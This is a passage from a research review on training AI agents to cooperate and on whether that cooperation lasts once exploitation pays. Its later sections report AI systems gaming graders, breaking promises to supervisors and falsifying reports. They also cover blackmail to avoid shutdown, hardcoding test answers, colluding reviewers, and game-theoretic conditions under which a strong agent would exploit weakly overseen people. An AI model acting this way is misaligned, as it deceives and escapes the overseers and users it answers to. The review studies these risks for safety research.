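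Long records also harm other agents. When one agent saw two past rounds and the other saw 80, the one that saw 80 usually cooperated less, by 28 points in the case of Llama 4 Scout. In groups of three, even one agent with a long record could lower everyone's earnings. A designer who wants a cooperative group may therefore need to decide how many past rounds its members can see, as well as which agents to include.

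### What ordinary post-training does

The same researchers then investigated where this weakness comes from in *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026). Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and usually train it again on people's preferences or on rewards. The later stages are together called *post-training*. The researchers took seven families of open models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a version from each stage. Copies of each of the 21 versions played 200-round games in seven social dilemmas.

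| Version of the model | Change in cooperation when agents saw 40 past rounds instead of 2 | Families in which cooperation fell |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After example answers | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preferences or rewards | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

These figures are averages over six games with two choices each. Most of the extra decline had already appeared after training on example answers. The further drop after preference or reward training was small and could be due to chance. Training in this study did change the models' weights, but it was meant to make them generally useful, not more or less cooperative.

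The table may show that post-training makes models worse at cooperating, or that models hardly respond to the game before post-training. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, players bear a cost to benefit others. When the total benefit fell from 2.4 to 1.1 times the cost, models that had not gone through post-training kept giving in 53% to 54% of rounds, about as often as a coin flip would produce. After post-training, models gave in 16% of rounds or fewer. In the public goods game, post-trained models also cut their contributions more when each contributed token returned less. Post-training therefore seems to make models more sensitive to payoffs and to what others have done, and it need not have removed an existing tendency to cooperate. This explanation is incomplete, because two of the seven families lost 6 to 8 points with a longer record even before post-training.

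The researchers also found that a model's behavior in a single decision is a poor predictor of its behavior in a long game. In the one-round public goods game, models with preference or reward training contributed 8.6 points more than models trained only on example answers, but over 200 rounds they contributed slightly less. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost, their 2.7-point lead became a 7.3-point deficit, and the comparison moved in that direction in all seven families. Hu and colleagues tested for lasting effects with a single decision, so their result might not hold over a longer game.

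A further experiment separated the effect of past behaviour from that of future incentives. The team showed models records from saved public goods games and told some of them that the current round was the last. In a last round, a player always loses points by contributing, whatever the others did before. Models that saw the record still contributed 12 to 16 points less than models that didn't, although the effect varied widely between model families. The models were reacting to how they had been treated, even with no strategic reason to.

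Later training can raise cooperation again. In the Nemotron-Cascade family, which the team followed through seven stages, a round of reinforcement learning on instruction following raised cooperation in single decisions and in long games. But cooperation still declined more with a longer record than it did before post-training.

### Fine-tuning on cooperative reasoning

If ordinary post-training can change cooperation by accident, deliberate training should be able to change it too. *Memory Curse* tested this on Mistral-7B, which had cooperated less when given a longer record of past play in all four of the paper's games. It trained a small set of weights added to the model, using examples of reasoning from the public goods game that considered long-term consequences. The examples were not selected by the action chosen, but 98% of them ended in cooperation.

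| Game, with 80 past rounds visible | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (the training game) | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money, and the one who claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense, so each is tempted to undercut. Cooperating means claiming the highest amount, which looks nothing like contributing to a pot, so the model can't have learned just to repeat an answer. It cooperated less reliably in this game than the table suggests, because at three of the shorter record lengths, one or two runs in eight fell into undercutting.

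The fine-tuned Mistral played only copies of itself, which cooperated in return. Its cooperation rate of nearly 100% therefore doesn't show whether its cooperation depends on what its partner does or is unconditional, like that of the summed-score agents of Piche and colleagues. Finding out would require pairing it with a persistent defector.

### A cooperative agent among others

Hsing and colleagues tested transfer to tasks less similar to the training task. They trained their "seed" agent on the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five discuss and vote on whether to cooperate in each of ten rounds. Each team scores 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 6 and the other scores −6. Scores are multiplied by three, five and ten in rounds five, eight and ten, respectively. A teacher model, Kimi-K2, generated the training data by playing 10,000 games against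 nine types of opponent. The researchers kept the examples in which it cooperated and argued for cooperating on principle, whatever the opponent had done, and discarded reasoning based on retaliation.

They then put the trained model, with no further training, into Sugarscape, a simulated world of 100 agents that need both sugar and spice to survive. Half use up sugar quickly and the other half spice, so agents live longer if they trade. After agreeing to a trade, each agent decides whether to deliver what it promised. They instructed all the agents to behave as exploiters. In a population of trained agents, 91.5% of encounters ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% among untrained agents. 85% of the trained agents survived to old age, compared with 13% of the untrained ones.

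This is strong evidence that the training carried over to a new kind of interaction and withstood a hostile prompt. But the new world also rewarded what the agents had learned, since those that traded lived longer and had more wealth when they died. Each agent also had a score from −1 (selfish) to 1 (altruistic), which it could adjust after each encounter. The trained agents' scores started at −0.8 and moved by only 0.046, so they behaved cooperatively while still describing themselves as selfish.

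A control experiment shows that the content of the training mattered. Hsing and colleagues trained the same model in the same way on general reasoning problems. A team of only these agents cooperated 31% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a team of only cooperative seeds.

The seed influenced its untrained teammates mostly through its arguments. When seeds could announce their vote but not explain it, cooperation with one seed per team fell from 62% to 38%. The seed outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when Gemini had a cooperative prompt. One seed also raised cooperation in teams from other model families, from about 65% to 92% for Llama 3.1 8B, with smaller and less consistent gains for Mistral Small 3.1. A seed trained the same way to argue for defection cut cooperation in Llama teams from 62% to 13%, so a badly trained agent can lower cooperation as much as a well-trained one raises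 it.

Influence spread much less when agents met in pairs. In Sugarscape populations with neutral instructions, about 35% of trades between untrained agents succeeded when there were no seeds, and between 30% and 38% did when seeds made up a fifth, two fifths or half of the population. The only clear improvement came late in the run with half the population trained, when 55% of these trades succeeded, compared with 18% without seeds.

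Hsing and colleagues also removed the seeds from teams that had reached stable cooperation and replaced them with untrained agents. Cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had included three seeds, and from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had included one, but stayed far above the 24.8% in teams that never had a seed. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that cooperative partners had no lasting effect, but their agents moved to a new game with strangers. The teams in Hsing and colleagues' study kept playing the same game and could still see the result of the previous round, which the seeds had helped to produce. Hsing and colleagues say that a fresh game among agents that had once met a seed would be a cleaner test.

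### Training on games made of numbers

The training material in the studies above was all written in words, and a model could learn from it to talk about cooperation. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) used no moral language and fine-tuned a model on multi-agent games that consisted only of numbers. It then tested the model in interactive environments whose content had nothing to do with those games. This test differed from the training more than any of the others did, and the model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions.

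The improvement appeared after training on iterated public goods games but not after training on two-player reciprocity games, and only when the environment's complexity suited the model's ability. A possible reason is that a two-player game teaches a model to respond to its partner's last move, while a public goods game teaches it that its actions affect several others at once, which applies more readily when nobody is reciprocating. If so, much of the work on cooperation has used the less useful game, since the iterated prisoner's dilemma has long been the standard.

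The researchers chose the game, but they also wrote explicit moral rewards, as *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) had done for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Their result is therefore evidence that the choice of environment affects how far a rewarded value spreads, but not that a designer could drop the reward and rely on the environment. The 35% reduction is the best case they found, so a typical reduction would be smaller.

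### Unfamiliar partners

Unlike these experiments, the 2024 Concordia Contest placed a model among many kinds of unfamiliar agents. It adapted the approach of Melting Pot to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all of which had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams could write only the *scaffolding*, the software around the model that manages its memory, prompts and calculations.

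The agents took part in five kinds of story, including friends choosing a pub, fruit merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike and villages negotiating a defence against raiders. The organisers tested them on new versions of these stories, in resident and visitor modes like those of Melting Pot. The teams didn't know in advance whom their agents would meet. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally.

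Agents scored 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, which fits the success of Hsing and colleagues' seed, whose training material consisted of persuasive arguments.

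Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, probably because the teams had tuned the scaffolding to the practice scenarios. Gemma 2 9B also sometimes lost track of its goal or produced irrelevant text. Today's models would probably do much better, but the contest still shows that an agent designed to cooperate in familiar scenarios can do much worse when the people, place and partners change.

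Most of these scenarios were designed so that an agent could achieve its own goal only by finding a gain it shared with others. A good score is therefore evidence of skill at cooperating but not of willingness to give something up.

### Why the results differ

Cooperation carried over almost completely in some of these experiments and disappeared in others. The experiments also differed in what the researchers changed, how closely the test resembled the training, and whether cooperating was still advantageous.

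| Work | What changed | What the test involved | Did cooperating pay in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Context | A single round of the same game, with strangers | No |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Context | A longer game, with punishment | Yes, if the others kept contributing |
| *The Memory Curse* (fine-tuned Mistral) | Weights, using selected reasoning | Three other repeated games, with copies of itself | Yes, because the copies cooperated too |
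| Hsing and colleagues | Weights, using selected arguments | A simulated trading world | Yes, because survival depended on trade |
| *Pedagogical Games* | Weights, using moral rewards | Unrelated interactive environments | The test counted harmful actions instead |
| *CoopShift* | Weights, by general post-training | Repeated dilemmas, with copies | Yes, if the copies kept cooperating |
| Smith and colleagues | Software around the model | New scenarios and partners | Usually, by design |

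The simplest explanation is that changes to the weights last and changes to the context don't, but the studies also tested the two under different conditions. Hu and colleagues removed the generous partners and the reason to cooperate at the same time, while the fine-tuned Mistral and the trading agents met new situations in which cooperating still benefited them. None of these studies tested a fine-tuned model in the single game with strangers, so part of the apparent advantage of training the weights may come from testing those models in situations where cooperation was a good idea.

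Differences between training and test environments matter less for language models than they did for the small agents that learned one kitchen and failed in the next. This is probably because a language model already connects these games. It has read about trust, betrayal and the long-term value of a good reputation, so examples from a single game can strengthen a general idea that it then applies to the others. Bad lessons spread this way as easily as good ones, which would also explain why Madmoun and Lahlou's lessons did harm. Agents learned from a three-round game that defection wins and applied that lesson to a ten-round game because its wording fit both.

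In all three cases where fine-tuning made a language model more cooperative in new settings, the designers had specified what they wanted by selecting examples of cooperative reasoning, selecting arguments for cooperation, or writing a moral reward. Models that learned from their own scores became greedy unless Piche and colleagues changed the learning rule, and even then the team tested them only in the games they had trained on. So there is good evidence that a cooperative tendency can spread across settings once a language model has it, but no comparable evidence yet that partners and environments alone can produce it.

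## What happens when cooperation stops paying

Most of the trained agents described so far learned to cooperate because cooperating earned them more. Such an agent might stop once cooperating earns it less, for instance when its partner can do nothing about cheating. We can calculate when that happens, but we need experiments to find out whether a trained agent would then change its behaviour, and the results so far are mixed.

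### The point at which defection pays

This example again uses Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, the two players meet again with probability d. The partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects in every later round. The threat is believable because once both players defect, neither gains by switching to cooperation alone.

An agent that always cooperates expects a total of 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d). An agent that defects gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating earns at least as much when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least one half.

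Now suppose the partner may be unable to retaliate, perhaps because it depends on the agent or has no means of stopping it. Let q be the probability that the partner can retaliate, and suppose that whether it can is fixed from the first defection onward. If it can't, it goes on cooperating and the agent collects 5 in every round. Each later round is then worth an average of q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q to a defector. The same comparison now gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4dq, so cooperation is stable only if dq is at least one half.

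At d = 0.9 a game lasts ten rounds on average, and an agent that always cooperates expects 30 points.

| Chance that the partner can retaliate (q) | Expected total from defecting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 21.2 |
| 0.56 | 29.8 |
| 0.4 | 35.6 |
| 0 | 50 |

The threshold for q is about 0.56. If q is below one half, no amount of repetition makes cooperation pay, because d can't exceed 1.

Poor monitoring is a smaller problem than having no way to respond. Suppose the partner can always withdraw but overlooks most defections, noticing each one with independent probability q. An agent that keeps defecting must then escape notice every time, and the condition for cooperation becomes dq ≥ 1 − d. At d = 0.9, noticing one defection in nine is enough to make cooperation the better choice. People who inspect an AI system's work only occasionally may still keep it honest if they can act on what they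 find.

### An agent much stronger than its partners

A stronger agent has a lower q, because it can hide what it does or prevent people from undoing it. It also earns more after its partner withdraws. If P is what the agent earns per round without its partner's help, the condition becomes dq ≥ 2/(5 − P). At P = 1, the threshold is the one half found above. An agent that can earn 2.5 alone needs a q of at least 0.89 when d is 0.9. One that can earn 3 alone has no reason of this kind to cooperate.

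Retaliation can also cost the partner too much. A company that runs its payroll and customer service through one AI system might keep the system after catching it cheating, because replacing it would cost more than the cheating does. In that case q is low even though the company knows about the cheating and could switch the system off.

These quantities change over time. An agent might face a dq of 0.8 during training and 0.3 some years later, when people rely on it more. Its good conduct early on would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. Ngo's imagined chief executive, which obeys until it has more power, poses the same problem.

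Small trained agents behave roughly as the condition predicts. DeepMind's XLand agents tended to dominate weaker versions of themselves, the learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues extorted naive partners, and the agents of Weis and colleagues defected against fixed partners that didn't reciprocate. But in the last two cases, training included the naive agents and fixed partners, so the agents had learned there to treat different partners differently. Neither case shows a cooperative agent turning against a partner that has become weak.

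Language models are less predictable, and at least some don't behave as a score-maximiser would. In the last round of a game of known length, d is zero, yet in Affonso's tests Claude Opus 4.6 often still cooperated in that round, while Gemini 3 Pro stopped.

### Valuing the partner or valuing the score

An agent that wants its partner to do well and an agent that wants a high score behave the same way whenever helping the partner raises the score. To tell them apart, researchers have to observe what they do when helping no longer raises the score.

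Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this for a closely related pair of motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A language model in reinforcement learning gets its score from a *grader*, an automated process that judges its output. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Telling the model what the grader likes is a poor test, because capable models often recognise that they are being tested. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

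The team therefore changed the model's beliefs by training one copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents have to cover both parties because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may assume that everyone else prefers it too. Comparing the two copies shows whose preference the model follows.

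The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needs to finish a piece of coding. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Saved version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
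|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model would have seemed honest to anyone who tested it only when it believed that honesty scores well. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model runs into trouble unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The team also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's influence grew over the training run, while the model's choices between users, leadership and an invented EU law changed much less. The growth was clear in only two of the four sets of tasks that the team examined most closely, and doubtful in the other two.

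The method can be trusted to some extent because it mostly identified the right party when the team trained models to please a known one. It also detected models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. That training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

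It is less clear how general the finding is. In December 2026, vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The effect may need longer training than Olmo had, or it may have come from something particular to OpenAI's run.

The o3 experiment bears on cooperation even though the run wasn't training in a social world and a grader isn't a co-player. Keeping a promise to a supervisor who can't enforce it is a cooperative act, and the late version's willingness to do it depended heavily on what it expected to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, warns that even a perfect grader might not prevent bad behaviour where grading is absent or "no longer has leverage", which is the case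 of a low q. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the wider family of such motives *fitness-seeking*. It counts writing the expected test answers into the code and playing down problems among the things current AI systems routinely do to score well.

### What continued training does to a cooperative habit

The discussion so far assumes that the agent's training is over. If training continues, for example because developers keep improving a model on new tasks, the reward can gradually weaken cooperation even in an agent that never calculates whether cooperation benefits it.

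Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait changes under reinforcement learning by the same rule that biologists use for traits under natural selection, the Price equation. For a trait that anyone can read off the model's output, the rule is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an output has, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. Suppose 40% of a model's outputs are cooperative, and one step makes each of them 1.1 times as likely. The cooperative share rises to 44%, and the covariance is 0.04, equal to the increase. Cooperation can increase even if the reward isn't based on it, as long as cooperative outputs tend to score well.

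One experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Following suggestions was correlated with reward, so training reinforced it, and the model kept doing it when the suggestions were wrong.

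The same process that builds a cooperative habit can weaken it if the developer moves on to tasks where cooperative outputs score badly. This happened when Piche and colleagues trained language models on the models' own scores.

The equation also implies some protection for cooperation. If every output has the trait, the trait doesn't vary, so its covariance with anything is zero and training can't reduce it. An agent that never tries defecting never finds out that defecting earns more reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this could slow the loss of cooperation. In its formula, each batch of training pushes a behaviour in proportion to how common the behaviour already is, multiplied by its advantage under the reward. Defection that occurs once in 10,000 attempts therefore initially gets a hundredth of the push that defection with the same advantage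 gets if it occurs once in 100. A companion formula, fitted on a single run, predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. A strong enough cooperative habit could therefore last a long time in training that doesn't favour it, though a capable model may think of defecting without first doing it by chance.

### Why variety can favour calculation

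Varied partners and environments stop agents from memorising one kitchen or one partner's routine, but they may also stop agents from forming simple habits of kindness. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model of training. On each attempt, a model either thinks about what the grader wants or uses a skill specific to that task. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and practice in one environment helps somewhat in others.

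Adding environments makes training more likely to favor thinking about the grader, provided that such thinking scores better on average at the start and carries over to new environments at least as well as the specific skills do. In the simulations, this held even when such thinking was very rare at first, as long as there were enough environments. The author presents this as a hypothesis. Readers objected that the model leaves out any penalty for the extra thinking, and that arithmetic also carries over widely without being reward-seeking.

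Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This would let researchers test arguments like the one about variety.

If the toy model is right, its consequence for training with varied partners depends on who the partners are. With a fixed amount of computing, more kinds of partner means less practice with each, so habits suited to one kind have little time to form. "Work out what pays here and do it" gets practice with all of them. If every partner can retaliate, then plain cooperation works everywhere too, and variety might favour it just as much. If the agent can safely exploit some of them, only the calculating strategy earns full marks. The pool used by Weis and colleagues was of the second sort, since it included random fixed strategies that could never withdraw for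 good. It produced cooperation among learners, but by this argument it was also a good school for calculators. (Their small networks had no concept of a grader, so what they could learn was to find the most profitable reply to each partner.)

Adding more variety may not undo this. As Højmark and colleagues point out, the usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on cases where the wrong and right goals lead to different behaviour. A reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly does well in those cases too.

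### Cooperation that leaves people out

The stability condition applies to each partner separately. Suppose an agent expects to meet all its partners again with probability 0.9. If other AI agents can always retaliate against it but people can do so only 30% of the time, dq is 0.9 for the AI agents and 0.27 for the people. An agent that acts only on the payoffs and can tell the two apart would cooperate with the AI agents and exploit the people, even with no hostility towards them. Telling them apart would be easy, because people are slower and write differently.

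Alliances of agents in Baker's Oasis game treated outsiders badly, and the winners of the Melting Pot Contest attacked strangers. The alliances learned this behavior in training, while the contest winners followed hand-written rules, and the outsiders were not people in either case. The people who cooked with Jha and colleagues' agent found it considerate, but everyone shared the score, so the agent had no reason to treat them badly.

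The obvious remedy of including people, or programs that imitate them, among the training partners depends on how often those partners retaliate. If the programs rarely retaliate, the agent learns to exploit people. If they retaliate reliably, it learns that cooperating with people is in its interest, but that lesson holds only until it notices that real people retaliate less.

Agents that are good at cooperating with each other may also be good at colluding. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects questioned separately by the police cooperate by saying nothing, which hurts the prosecutor's case. Suppose two AI agents review each other's code under the usual payoffs, where each gets 3 if both overlook the other's shortcuts, 5 for reporting a partner who stays silent, and 1 if both report. If the same pair keeps working together with d = 0.9, mutual silence is stable by the same calculation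 that showed cooperation to be stable.

A manager who wants honest reviews should therefore do the opposite of what a designer does to encourage cooperation. Reshuffling the pairs so that two agents meet again with a probability of only 0.2 makes reporting worthwhile, and so does hiding who made a report, which lowers q. A public record of sanctions, like the one Vinitsky and colleagues used, could undo both measures because agents that never worked with the informer could punish it. Hsing and colleagues found, with a seed they trained to argue for defection, that persuasion can support bad agreements as well as good ones.

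### Whether a cooperative habit can outlast its cause

One reply is that human kindness has outlasted the conditions that produced it. People give blood to strangers and leave money to charities in their wills, though neither act does much to help them survive or have more children. Evolution selected for reproduction, but it produced affection and guilt, which now motivate people even when acting on them doesn't help them reproduce. A trained agent could likewise develop something like concern for its partners and keep it in situations where it brings no reward.

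The comparison with human evolution is encouraging up to a point. None of our ancestors understood reproductive success and could plan for it, so feelings were probably the best substitute available to natural selection. A language model, however, can recognize that it is in training and reason about its score. The late version of o3 relied more on beliefs about the grader than the early version did, so in that run, more training moved the model away from habit. Human kindness is also uneven where the other side can't retaliate, as our treatment of farm animals shows. Ngo similarly remarks that people would care about more species if our ancestors had cooperated with them.

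Experiments give this reply little support. Hsing and colleagues' teams kept cooperating after losing their seeds, but only in the same game. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, living among altruists had little effect on how agents later behaved with strangers. Claude Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation comes from its training as a whole, and there is no evidence that varied co-players caused it.

A second reply is that the designer can punish defections in training that the partner can't. With q at zero, defecting gains the agent 2 points a round, so a penalty F applied with probability m makes cooperating at least as good as defecting if mF is at least 2. In training the designer sees everything, so m is 1 and a penalty of slightly more than 2 is enough. After release m drops. If somebody audits one round in fifty, the penalty has to be at least 100, unless the agent has learned a disposition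 to cooperate that doesn't depend on penalties.

It is hard to tell whether an agent has learned not to exploit weak partners or only that graders penalize exploitation, since both would earn the same score from such graders. The belief-changing method could help check this after training, by teaching copies of the agent that the grader now rewards exploiting the weak and seeing whether they start doing so.

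This second reply has better experimental support than the first. Hsing and colleagues' agents, trained on examples of unconditional cooperation, kept their promises even when instructed to exploit others, and the moral rewards in *Pedagogical Games* reduced harmful actions in unrelated settings. But neither study tested agents with a partner they could safely exploit. Hsing and colleagues' agents relied on trade to survive, and *Pedagogical Games* counted harmful actions in general. The designer also has to recognise exploitation to penalise it, so this reply still depends partly on reward specification.

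People could also try to keep q high rather than prepare the agent for a low one. Suppose a person alone can retaliate with probability 0.3, and three other AI systems each have the same probability of being able to retaliate on the person's behalf. If the four are independent, at least one can retaliate with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. At d = 0.9, this raises dq from 0.27 to 0.68, above the threshold. The independence assumption fails if the helpers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, and the helpers provide no protection if they collude with the agent they are meant to restrain.

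### Selection beyond the designer's control

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that designers' choices may not determine whether AI agents stay cooperative. In his argument, competing companies and armed forces copy the agents that serve them best and drop the rest. Agents under looser constraints have more options, so an agent that may break the law when it won't get caught will sometimes do better than one that never breaks it, and will spread. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread at others' expense, whatever the agent's intentions. Even if some developers build altruistic agents, others will build less altruistic ones that displace them. Hendrycks also doubts that the mechanisms behind human altruism will carry over to AI. Selfish people still need other people to get things done, but AI agents may eventually not need them. In a prisoner's dilemma, this corresponds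 to a high P, the payoff each side gets when both defect.

Selection doesn't always favour selfishness among AI agents. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, selection for cheap answers ruined accuracy, and selfish instructions spread among the users in Willis and colleagues' study, especially in large groups. But in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player games, selection mostly worked against aggression. Selection tends to favour cooperation where the same partners meet repeatedly and can respond to each other.

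Hendrycks compares AI development to natural selection, but for now people choose which agents to copy, much as breeders chose the tamest foxes. Owners will drop an agent if they find out that it cheats them. However, a company may be content with an agent that misleads its competitors or quietly breaks rules on its behalf. Selection by customers therefore gives some reason to expect agents to be loyal to whoever pays for them, and hardly any reason to expect them to treat third parties well.

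Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is fixed, and suggests careful design of agents' motives, constraints on what they may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation. Coordination between countries and companies could also weaken the competition that drives the process. In this report's terms, institutions that encourage cooperation would have to ensure someone can still retaliate on behalf of the people an agent might harm, including people who never bought it.

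## Comparison with rewarding or teaching the values directly

Retaliation by a partner or an institution restrains an agent from outside. Designers can also try to give the agent the values they want by writing them into its reward or by training it on text that explains them. These direct methods have had some success, although environment and population design were supposed to make them unnecessary.

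### Giving an agent a share of its partner's reward

The simplest direct method rewards an agent partly for its partner's score. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 0.5 weighs both rewards equally.

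In the two-player Stag Hunt, suppose hunting together pays 2 each, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone loses 2. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. Two learners that start out doubting each other will therefore settle on foraging, although both would do better hunting together. An agent with α = 0.5 also loses when its partner hunts alone, so its threshold drops to 37.5%. It starts hunting sooner, which gives its partner more reason to hunt too. A designer who controls only one agent can thus raise the payoff of both. In the experiments on this game, one prosocial agent did almost as well as two.

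Larger groups were harder to help. In one game, five players each choose how much effort to put in, and the result depends on whoever puts in the least. Even several prosocial agents sometimes made no difference, probably because one reluctant player can hold everyone back.

The Stag Hunt is also an easy case, since nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts. In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, an agent with α = 0.5 does best by cooperating whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner can defect every round and earn 5 points while the agent earns 0. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on summed scores had the same weakness.

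Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) show how to calculate the largest fraction of its reward each agent can keep, sharing the rest with the others, while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. For Axelrod's payoffs it is 60%. In a public goods game with equal sharing, it is the pot's multiplier divided by the number of players. With a doubled pot, four players can each keep half of their reward, but a hundred players can keep only 2%, so they would care almost entirely about one another. The researchers also point out that self-interested parties have no reason to adopt social preferences just because the group would benefit, and they suggest binding contracts to share rewards instead. A company that trains all the agents in a system can ignore this problem, unlike companies whose agents compete with one another.

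### Writing a moral rule into the reward

Tennant and colleagues turned two moral theories into reward functions for Gemma2-2b, a small language model, in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The rule-based *deontological* reward was -3 points if the model defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise. The *utilitarian* reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The prompt never named the game and called the moves "action1" and "action2".

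A model trained only on its own payoffs against Tit for Tat learned to defect. A model trained with the deontological reward almost never defected against a cooperator. The team also trained some models selfishly for the first half of training and morally for the second half, and in later tests these played much like models that received only moral training. So later training can undo a selfish strategy, although this one had far less time to become entrenched than the motives Ngo worries about.

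The team then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the moves and a partner that played at random. The deontological model kept to its rule almost perfectly. The utilitarian model cooperated all the time, even in a game where the highest total payoff required defecting. Its reward had been the players' total payoff, but in the prisoner's dilemma it was trained on, cooperating always raised that total, so it learned to cooperate instead. Specifying a value exactly in the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. The models had also tied particular moves to the labels used in training, and swapping the labels' meanings changed their behaviour.

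The deontological result is more interesting because the random partner could not retaliate, and the model still didn't exploit it. But nobody had told the model this, so the test doesn't show how it would treat a partner it knew to be weak.

### Training on reasons, principles and stories

Anthropic has tried teaching its Claude models why some conduct is better than other conduct. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in invented scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

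| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model resists temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, and the model explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The model advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

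In the second row, every example showed the model behaving well in a scenario much like the test, yet misconduct fell by only a third. To get examples with better reasoning, the team instructed the model to think about matters such as honesty and respect for rules while writing its answers, then deleted these instructions before training on the answers.

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma of whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model helps them think it through. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, so nearly all the benefit depended on the quality of the answers. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on scenarios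 like the test.

Passing the test was also a poor guide to other behavior in Anthropic's released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test, and Claude Opus 4.5 had not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, in the same form as the text that models first learn from. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

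Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey writes for the same company's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, and reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide things they weren't allowed to do. This can be reconciled with the results above. The fall from 22% to 15% is an example of poor generalisation. The better methods came from trying many sets of examples and comparing their scores on the same few scenarios, so the final 1% is probably better than a fresh test would show, though the broader audit is some protection against this. The advice experiment is good evidence that values can carry over to quite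 different situations, but finding examples that achieved this took careful work.

### Whether kindness needs innate drives

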